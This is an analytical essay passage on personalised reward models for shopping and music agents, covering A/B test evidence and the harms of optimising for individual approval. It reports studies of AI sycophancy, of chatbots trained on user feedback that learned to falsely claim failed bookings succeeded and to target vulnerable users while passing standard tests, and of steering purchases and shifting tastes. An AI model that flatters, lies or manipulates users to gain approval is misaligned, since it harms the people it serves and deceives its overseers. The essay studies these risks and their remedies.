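*E-GenRM* does not specify what the control group received. It could have been the agent before this training, an agent trained with the general judge, or whatever version Taobao was already running. In the first case, the test measures the benefit of the whole training process, much of which the general judge might also have delivered. In the second, it measures the advantage of E-GenRM over the general judge. The paper also does not specify whether the live agent was trained with GRPO or DPO.

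The size of the gains is also uncertain. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. Estimating from the p-values with the usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.04 to 2.7 points for effective assistance and 0.6 to 4.1 points for satisfaction. Because three measures were tested, a common correction for multiple comparisons lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0167. The gains in satisfaction and card coverage meet this stricter threshold, but the gain in effective assistance doesn't.

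Customers may have been more satisfied for reasons unrelated to taste. The slowest responses arrived sooner, and the agent presumably showed product cards more often, which would save people from searching for the products it mentioned. Given these changes and the nearly identical personalisation scores under GRPO, it is unreasonable to credit personalisation alone for the live gain.

However, customers could still notice a small difference, in either direction, despite the nearly identical offline scores of 0.529 and 0.528. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (2026) describes a Spotify test with millions of users, in which two ranking models performed similarly on the usual offline measures. In live use, one of them increased the number of tracks streamed by 0.75% and reduced skips by 0.61%.

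### Preference tuning in music services

Spotify combines a reward model with DPO to personalise its music agent. According to daily.dev's summary of a Spotify Research post, the system learns from listening behaviour in a continuous loop that the company calls a "Preference Tuning Flywheel". In such a loop, the reward model ranks several playlists that the agent made for the same request, and DPO trains the agent on the best and worst. The improved agent then makes new playlists, and listeners' reactions to them provide data for the next round.

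Personalised reward models are better suited to recommending music than kettles. A listener may play or skip dozens of tracks in a day, while a shopper buys a kettle only every few years, so the model soon gets more evidence about the listener. A bad recommendation also wastes only a few seconds of a listener's time, so the agent can try something new with less risk.

DPO increased listening time by 4%, according to daily.dev's summary of another Spotify post about its AI Playlist feature. This is encouraging evidence for preference tuning, but we can't tell from the figure how much of the gain came from learning individual listeners' tastes and how much came from learning to make better playlists for anyone. A generic reward could also teach an agent to avoid duplicate tracks or follow the requested mood.

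A larger gain followed work on planning and tool use rather than preferences. *Bootstrapping Conversational Recommendation Agents At Spotify* (Cardet, 2026) describes an agent that answers requests such as "recommend Italian indie artists I haven't heard before". Before the launch, Spotify generated artificial conversations and used a coding agent to find and fix errors in how the music agent planned its work and used its tools. In live tests against an earlier product, listening rose by 14%, weekly active users rose by 5% and the skip rate fell by 5%. The earlier product could only refine a listening session, so much of the gain may have come from letting people ask for more things. The tests behind the 14% and the 4% had different starting points, so the larger figure is not evidence that fixing tool use matters more than tuning to preferences.

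*MuChator* (2026) describes a conversational agent for Douyin Music, a Chinese streaming app. The agent is trained with GRPO, and its personalisation reward comes from the ranking model in the app's existing recommender. Because that model already predicted what each listener would like, the company didn't need to learn individual tastes again from comparisons of text. In offline tests, the agent scored 8.4 for personalisation, compared with 7.1 for a version of the language model Qwen3-8B trained only on examples.

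*MuChator* also reports better results than a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a live test that tracked active days, listening time and clicks for about a month. But the new agent had received extra training on music knowledge as well as the new reward, so the improvement may have come from that training rather than from better personalisation.

### Weighing choices against a customer's history

Spotify and Douyin treat behaviour as a guide to taste, but purchases can mislead, as earlier sections described. Park and colleagues used a language model to judge whether people's choices fitted their histories. Their method, Conflict-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (C-APO), uses these judgments to set how much a recommender learns from each choice. It weighs *revealed preference* against what they call *coherent preference*, the choice a person would be expected to make if they acted consistently with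 their past behaviour.

C-APO compares the chosen item, c, with the two random items that the language model also scored for coherence with the person's history. The random item with the higher score is the "hard" alternative, h, and the other is the "easy" one, e. Training starts from a formula that extends Bradley–Terry to a ranking of three:

P(c, then h, then e) = e^(g_c) / (e^(g_c) + e^(g_h) + e^(g_e)) × e^(g_h) / (e^(g_h) + e^(g_e))

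Here g is the DPO reward for each item. The first fraction is the probability that the chosen item comes first, and the other is the probability that the hard alternative beats the easy one. By itself, this formula would always push the chosen item to the top. C-APO therefore multiplies the gap between each pair of rewards by a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = Φ((coherence of one − coherence of the other) / √(sum of their variances))

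The function Φ converts the difference in coherence into the probability that the first item really is more coherent than the second. The variances allow for errors in the language model's scores, and a smaller network also adjusts those scores.

Suppose Ben, whose history includes many quiet appliances, buys the loud $22 kettle as a present for his mother, and the quiet $48 kettle is the hard alternative. If the loud kettle has a coherence of 3, the quiet one 5, and both variances are 1, the weight on the loud kettle's advantage is 0.08. With the coherence scores reversed, it would be 0.92. If the two rewards start out equal, training therefore pushes the chosen kettle's reward above the other's about 12 times as strongly when the purchase fits Ben's history as when it doesn't.

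In a live test, C-APO achieved 1.65 times the click-through rate of existing models. Because this figure is relative, the actual rise could be from 2% to 3.3% or from 0.2% to 0.33%. The improvement is much larger than in the Taobao and Spotify results, but the measures are too different to rank the methods. C-APO recommends items from a list and does not search, negotiate or buy as an agent would.

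Clicks are an awkward measure for this method because C-APO assumes that people's choices can be a poor guide to what they want, and people click with very little thought. The model also writes a reason for each recommendation, which Park and colleagues intend to be persuasive. If customers in the live test saw these reasons, some of the extra clicks may have come from more persuasive writing. A follow-up could show the same reasons with both models' recommendations and count how many purchases customers kept.

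### What an A/B test can establish

A/B tests are better evidence than offline scores of how a change in the product affects customers, because they measure the behaviour of real customers rather than of a language model standing in for them. Customers are assigned to groups at random, which makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Comparing people who use an agent with people who don't is less reliable, because the two groups may also differ in age, income or interest in shopping.

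But an A/B test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two versions. To isolate the effect of personalising the reward, Taobao could train two agents the same way, but give the reward model each customer's own history for one agent and a random customer's history for the other. If both agents still had the correct history in their prompts, a difference in results would show what personalising the reward adds to prompting.

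Such a test would need a lot of data. The reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.69 points for the rate of effective assistance. If the personalised part of the reward raises that rate by 0.5 points, Taobao would need a standard error of about 0.18 points to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That would require about 15 times as many observations. Large shops have enough customers for this, but a smaller shop could easily miss a real benefit.

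The average can also hide a fall in satisfaction among the customers whom personalisation should help most. A rise of 2.33 points could mean that 90% of customers became 3 points more satisfied and the other 10% became 3.7 points less satisfied. If people like Ben are in the 10%, the reward has made the original problem worse. A company could check for this by defining groups before the test begins and reporting results separately for customers whose past choices differ from the majority's.

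Because live tests are slow, companies would like to rely on offline evaluations instead. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) writes for Spotify that this can work, but only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and may stop being true. Noise makes these assumptions harder to check. In one of his examples, an offline evaluation appears to explain 24% of the variation in live results when it really explains 60%. This could happen if real differences accounted for only 40% of the variation in measured live results, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Noise might also be why some of the correlations that Rezk and colleagues found between reward accuracy and output quality were weak, though they compared two offline measures.

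### Clicks, satisfaction and being well served

Even a perfect A/B test can only show an effect on what the company measures, and clicks are a particularly poor measure for shopping agents. An agent that understands Ben's preferences might find his kettle straight away and get one click, while an agent that shows him eight kettles that aren't quite right could get several. Time spent has the same problem, because people use shopping agents partly to save time.

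Satisfaction is closer to what customers care about, but ratings depend on when the company asks for them. *E-GenRM* doesn't define its satisfaction rate. If customers gave their ratings at the end of a conversation, they were judging the agent's manner and the product's description, because the product hadn't arrived yet. A customer might be happy with a kettle that the agent described as quiet, then find a week later that it rattles. A 14-day test may also end before some customers have used their purchases enough to regret them.

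*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the mix of music and podcasts Spotify recommends. The system's reward targets short-term engagement, and its developers leave long-term satisfaction to future work. Spotify nevertheless deployed the system in March 2025, after it had improved several engagement measures.

Return visits are a more promising measure than time spent, and Axios' *Spotify bets on taste as differentiator in the AI era* (2026) reports that Spotify plans to prioritise both. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a person's considered self decides whether to visit a site, so return visits contain information that session length doesn't. They are less useful for a shop, since a customer with a good kettle has no reason to come back for another. A shop could instead look at returned products, complaints, repeat orders of things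 that run out, and answers to a question sent a month after delivery.

These signals arrive slowly, which makes them difficult to use for training. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) addresses this delay at Spotify, which wanted to recommend content that leads to lasting listening habits but had to wait to see whether they formed. The method predicts the final outcome and updates the prediction as partial evidence arrives, and it improved results substantially in a live test. A shop that wants customers to keep their kettles for at least 60 days could do something similar. Its records might show that 96% of buyers who don't complain in the first ten days keep their kettles that long, compared with 50% of those who do complain. If one in five buyers of a new kettle complains in the first ten days, the shop can predict that about 87% will keep it (0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.50). This prediction is reliable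 only while the relationship between early complaints and keeping the kettle stays the same. If an agent learned to talk people out of complaining, the prediction would be too high.

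## Evidence of harm from optimising for individual preferences

An agent could learn to exploit a reward built from people's reactions by talking customers out of complaining, flattering them or changing what they want. The data behind the reward can also help a seller steer purchases, or it can expose facts that customers meant to keep private.

The evidence for these four harms is uneven. Flattery has appeared in a live service, and audits have found that Amazon's rankings favour its own brands, but neither case is known to involve a personalised reward model. Experiments on people have shown that a chatbot can steer purchases, and a study of real conversations has shown that models can infer some people's political views. So far, only simulations support the claim that training leads systems to change people's tastes or to single out vulnerable users.

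### Agreement as a route to approval

Suppose Ben says that copper kettles never need descaling, which is false. If he gives a thumbs-up to 60% of replies that correct him and 75% of replies that agree, training on his approval will favour agreement. If he had said that he likes the look of copper, agreeing would have been right, because that is a matter of taste. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish the two cases. A generic reward model can learn that people enjoy agreement on average, while a personalised one can also learn who enjoys it most and what they believe.

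Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement and flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, released it anyway.

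This is the strongest evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong, and it shows that a favourable A/B test can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about personalisation, because OpenAI describes adding users' ratings to the training of one shared model, not fitting a reward to each user. OpenAI also changed several other things at the same time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI observed that a single default personality could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users, which is an argument for more personalisation.

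OpenAI also reported that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this using conversations that 38 US college students had with a research chatbot over two weeks. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from each student's conversations, and measured how often the models avoided pointing out any wrongdoing. Adding a memory profile of the student increased this behaviour by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Some of the increase may be unrelated to information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable after artificial conversations that didn't come from any of the students.

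Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated these effects. They wrote 3,298 messages in which fictional users invited agreement, and counted only agreement that the facts or the situation did not justify. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the researchers designed the messages to provoke flattery, these figures show how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often they flatter real customers.

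Both studies put user information in the prompt of a finished model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead studied training, using GRPO to train a small model on written rubrics. They picked 20 values, including supportiveness, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. One rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". Rubrics that emphasised the 20 values led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for rubrics that emphasised their opposites. The gap is modest but grew throughout training. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. A personalised rubric for a customer who "likes encouragement" could also encourage sycophancy, even without mentioning agreement.

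One remedy is to ignore the profile on factual questions. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to consider whether they needed the user's information before answering. On a scale where 100 means no drift towards the user's views, GPT-5.4-mini scored 99.5 without any user information, 20.3 with a profile and past conversations, and 48.0 when it first considered whether it needed them. This step recovered about a third of the loss. The scale counts any tilt towards the user's preferences as a fault, so it is a harsh test for a shopping agent.

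### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

A system that earns rewards over many purchases has another way to improve its score. Its total is

r(purchase 1, taste 1) + r(purchase 2, taste 2) + …

and its early purchases can affect the later tastes. Suppose Ana likes coffee from small roasters, and a shop can supply coffee that she values at 6 per order. She values the shop's own capsules at 3, but after two orders she would get used to them and value them at 9. Over ten orders, respecting her taste earns 60, while pushing capsules earns 2·3 + 8·9 = 78. Judged by her original taste, the capsules are worth only 30.

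*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated this incentive with artificial users who gradually adopted tastes they expected to be easier to satisfy. It compared a recommender that maximised only the next choice with others trained on long-term engagement, then scored the same recommendations against three sets of tastes.

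| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes formed under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term training produced the most engagement but the worst results when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty improved those results but reduced engagement. However, the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum of the three columns, so its high total is evidence that the method can optimise that objective, not that the objective captures what is good for people. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that recommenders would benefit from shifting users' tastes, and real tastes may be harder to shift.

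An agent trained with GRPO on single purchases has little incentive to change a shopper's future tastes. Repeat orders and return visits measure satisfaction better than clicks do, but rewarding either would give the agent a stronger incentive to change those tastes.

Training on immediate feedback can also teach a chatbot to manipulate users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on ratings from simulated users. One chatbot had to make travel bookings with a tool that failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip. In another test, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and give them that encouragement, while treating almost everyone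 else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change.

The users were language models following instructions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. It does show why average satisfaction is a poor safeguard once an agent can tell its users apart. Adding ordinary safety examples as a remedy did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model veto harmful conversations helped in some tests, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying and started discouraging the trip more often.

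It is also hard to define which changes in preferences are unwanted. Someone who develops a taste for better coffee may be glad of it, and experiments on constructed preferences suggest that Ben may not have a prior view on whether quiet is worth $26. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

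### The seller's interest in the customer's tastes

The company with the best record of a customer's purchases often profits from the next sale. Amazon says its assistant, renamed Alexa for Shopping in May 2026, uses each customer's shopping activity to tailor suggestions. It also offers advertisers sponsored prompts inside the same assistant. According to Amazon figures reported by Search Engine Land, more than 300 million customers used the assistant in 2025, and the prompts raise conversions by 6%. This shows a conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone bought the wrong thing.

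Suppose a shop trains its agent on

value to the customer + 0.2 × profit in dollars

The quiet kettle is worth 4 to Ben and earns the shop $5, for a total of 5. The shop's own kettle rattles a little, so it is worth only 3 to him, but it earns $15, for a total of 6. The agent would therefore buy him the shop's kettle, even though he would prefer the quiet one. An accurate model of his taste would make this safer for the shop, because the model could predict how much rattling he would tolerate before returning the kettle.

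Audits of live services support part of this account. Journalists at The Markup collected pairs of top search results from Amazon and trained a model to predict which came first. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeats the analysis with several models of similar accuracy, and in every one the most important feature was whether the product was an Amazon brand. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites a separate 2021 audit, which found that Amazon's recommendations also favoured its own brands. These audits cover ranked lists, not agents, and a model trained to predict rankings without access to Amazon's systems can't fully establish why Amazon chose them.

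*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) audited how live chatbots presented products. Among answers that recommended something, ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79%, Gemini in 7% and Google's AI Overviews in 2%. The audit used logged-out sessions, so it could not detect steering based on a customer's history. A confident recommendation also does not show that an advertiser influenced it. But people may act on such recommendations. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) uses browsing records and reports that assistants can draw people towards brands they had not previously engaged with.

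*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best evidence of how far a chatbot can steer buyers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a research shop, and secretly labelled a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
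|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People who noticed no bias scored zero for accuracy. Placement alone had little effect, so most of the effect must have come from the chatbot's words. The warning and labels, the usual legal remedy, did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose sponsored books.

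The size of the harm is less clear. Because Salvi and colleagues sponsored books at random, the sponsored ones were as good as the rest on average. People in every group were about equally likely to keep their book when offered $1 instead, and learning about the persuasion lowered the share who kept it by only about five percentage points. A real shop would promote products by profit or advertising fee, which could harm customers more. The chatbots also had no purchase histories, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal data makes persuasion stronger.

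Customers can resist some steering themselves. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), adding a short instruction to the user's prompt removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, but it did not work for harmful sponsored products. Customers also have to know that they need the instruction. A better remedy is to keep profit out of the agent's reward, then test whether its purchases stay the same, as they should, when the only change is which products are sponsored or profitable. Outsiders can rarely run this test because the platform controls the data.

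The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, has published guidance for businesses that use AI agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the CMA's view is that an agent which steers consumers against their economic interests is likely to break the law. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026, which requires OpenAI to undergo independent audits. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* describes a suit in which the US Federal Trade Commission and 22 states allege that Amazon overcharged advertisers, not that it misled shoppers. Amazon disputes the claim and argues that favouring relevant ads over the highest bids saved advertisers money.

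### What a record of taste reveals

A user representation can reveal information that the shop never recorded, such as a health condition. Suppose 5% of customers have diabetes, and 40% of them regularly buy sugar-free sweets, compared with 2% of other customers. A customer who regularly buys these sweets has a 51% chance of having diabetes. If they also make a second, independent purchase that is five times as common among people with diabetes, the chance rises to 84%. A user representation that predicts both purchases well will contain much of this information.

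Jain and colleagues measured this kind of inference with political views. They had two models guess each student's views from two weeks of ordinary conversations. The students judged Claude Sonnet 4's guesses somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT-4.1 Mini's in 71%. Claude could have done as well by always guessing "liberal", since 17 of the 38 students (45%) described themselves as liberal or very liberal. GPT-4.1 Mini's result suggests real inference, though the sample was small. Conversations may also reveal more about politics than kettle purchases do, and neither model was a reward model.

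An agent can also reveal personal information in its answers. Wang and colleagues gave models profiles that included health and emotional state, then asked unrelated questions. On a scale where 100 means no needless personal references, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 97. When past conversations were added, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 16, or 91 if it first checked whether the information was relevant. This check would stop an agent from mentioning Ben's health to a seller, but the agent could still use that information when choosing products.

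Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite investigations which found that live assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity, shared consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics, which users may not expect. A compact summary of someone's tastes would make such data more valuable.

Wang and colleagues recommend collecting less data, asking for consent and letting users delete what a system remembers. But if Ana deletes "has diabetes" from a written summary, her purchases still imply it. A shop could test what remains by training a separate model to predict health or beliefs from its user vectors and checking whether it is more accurate than guessing. Removing the information may make recommendations worse, because people with diabetes want different food.

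### Whether a shared reward can restrain the personal one

The main remedy for harmful personalisation is to add a shared reward for safety and honesty that is the same for every user. Dong and colleagues' finding that personalisation can cut scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20% is a further reason to want one. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

total = w × shared reward + personal reward

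Suppose an honest reply about copper kettles earns a shared reward of 1 and a false one earns 0. For a customer who would choose the flattering falsehood 88% of the time, its personal reward is 2 higher than that of the honest reply. For one who would choose it 98% of the time, the gap is about 4. If the shared reward has a weight of w = 3, the agent tells the first customer the truth and lies to the second. The sum therefore fails for the customers who are easiest to flatter. PARPO's weighted sum has the same weakness.

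OpenAI's withdrawn update is the closest thing to a live test. The company believes that its changes, including a reward based on user ratings, together weakened the influence of a primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy, even though that primary reward was still in place.

A weighted sum can work if the personal reward has a ceiling. If the personal reward always lies between 0 and 1, and the shared reward is either 0 or 1, any weight w above 1 on the shared reward is enough. But honesty usually comes in degrees. For a reply with an honesty score of 0.9 to always beat one with 0.8, w must exceed 10. An error of 0.05 in the honesty score then changes the total by more than half the range of the personal reward, and the agent would barely respond to taste.

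A threshold avoids this trade-off. With both rewards between 0 and 1, the developer can set

total = personal reward, if the shared reward reaches the threshold

total = shared reward − 1, if it doesn't

Any attempt that fails the check now scores below zero, so it ranks below every attempt that passes, however much it appeals to the user. Cheng and colleagues' shopping agent, which had a generic reward, used checks in a similar way.

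Even this doesn't make the rule absolute, because training maximises the average score. A sales pitch that scores 0.9 when it passes the check and −0.5 when it fails, which happens 5% of the time, averages 0.83. That is higher than a careful answer that always passes and scores 0.6. Developers would also need to cap the failure rate or block failed answers before the customer sees them. These measures only work on problems the check can detect. Williams and colleagues' veto caught lies about bookings but missed subtler discouragement. A check on honesty would also allow a truthful recommendation of the shop's own kettle or a slow change in Ana's taste in coffee, and it would do nothing about a leaked user vector.

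Somebody must also decide what the shared part contains. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al., 2023) lists the benefits and risks of personalised language models and proposes three tiers of rules. Governments set limits that apply to everyone, companies add their own within those limits, and users personalise what remains. For a shopping agent, the law could forbid misleading claims, the shop could refuse to infer customers' health from their purchases, and Ben could ask for quiet appliances.

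The proposal specifies who may override whom, whereas in a weighted sum this depends on the size of the numbers. Its weak point in shopping is the middle tier. A shop that earns more from its own kettles has little reason to forbid its agent from favouring them, so the limit would have to come from the law or from an agent that works for the customer.
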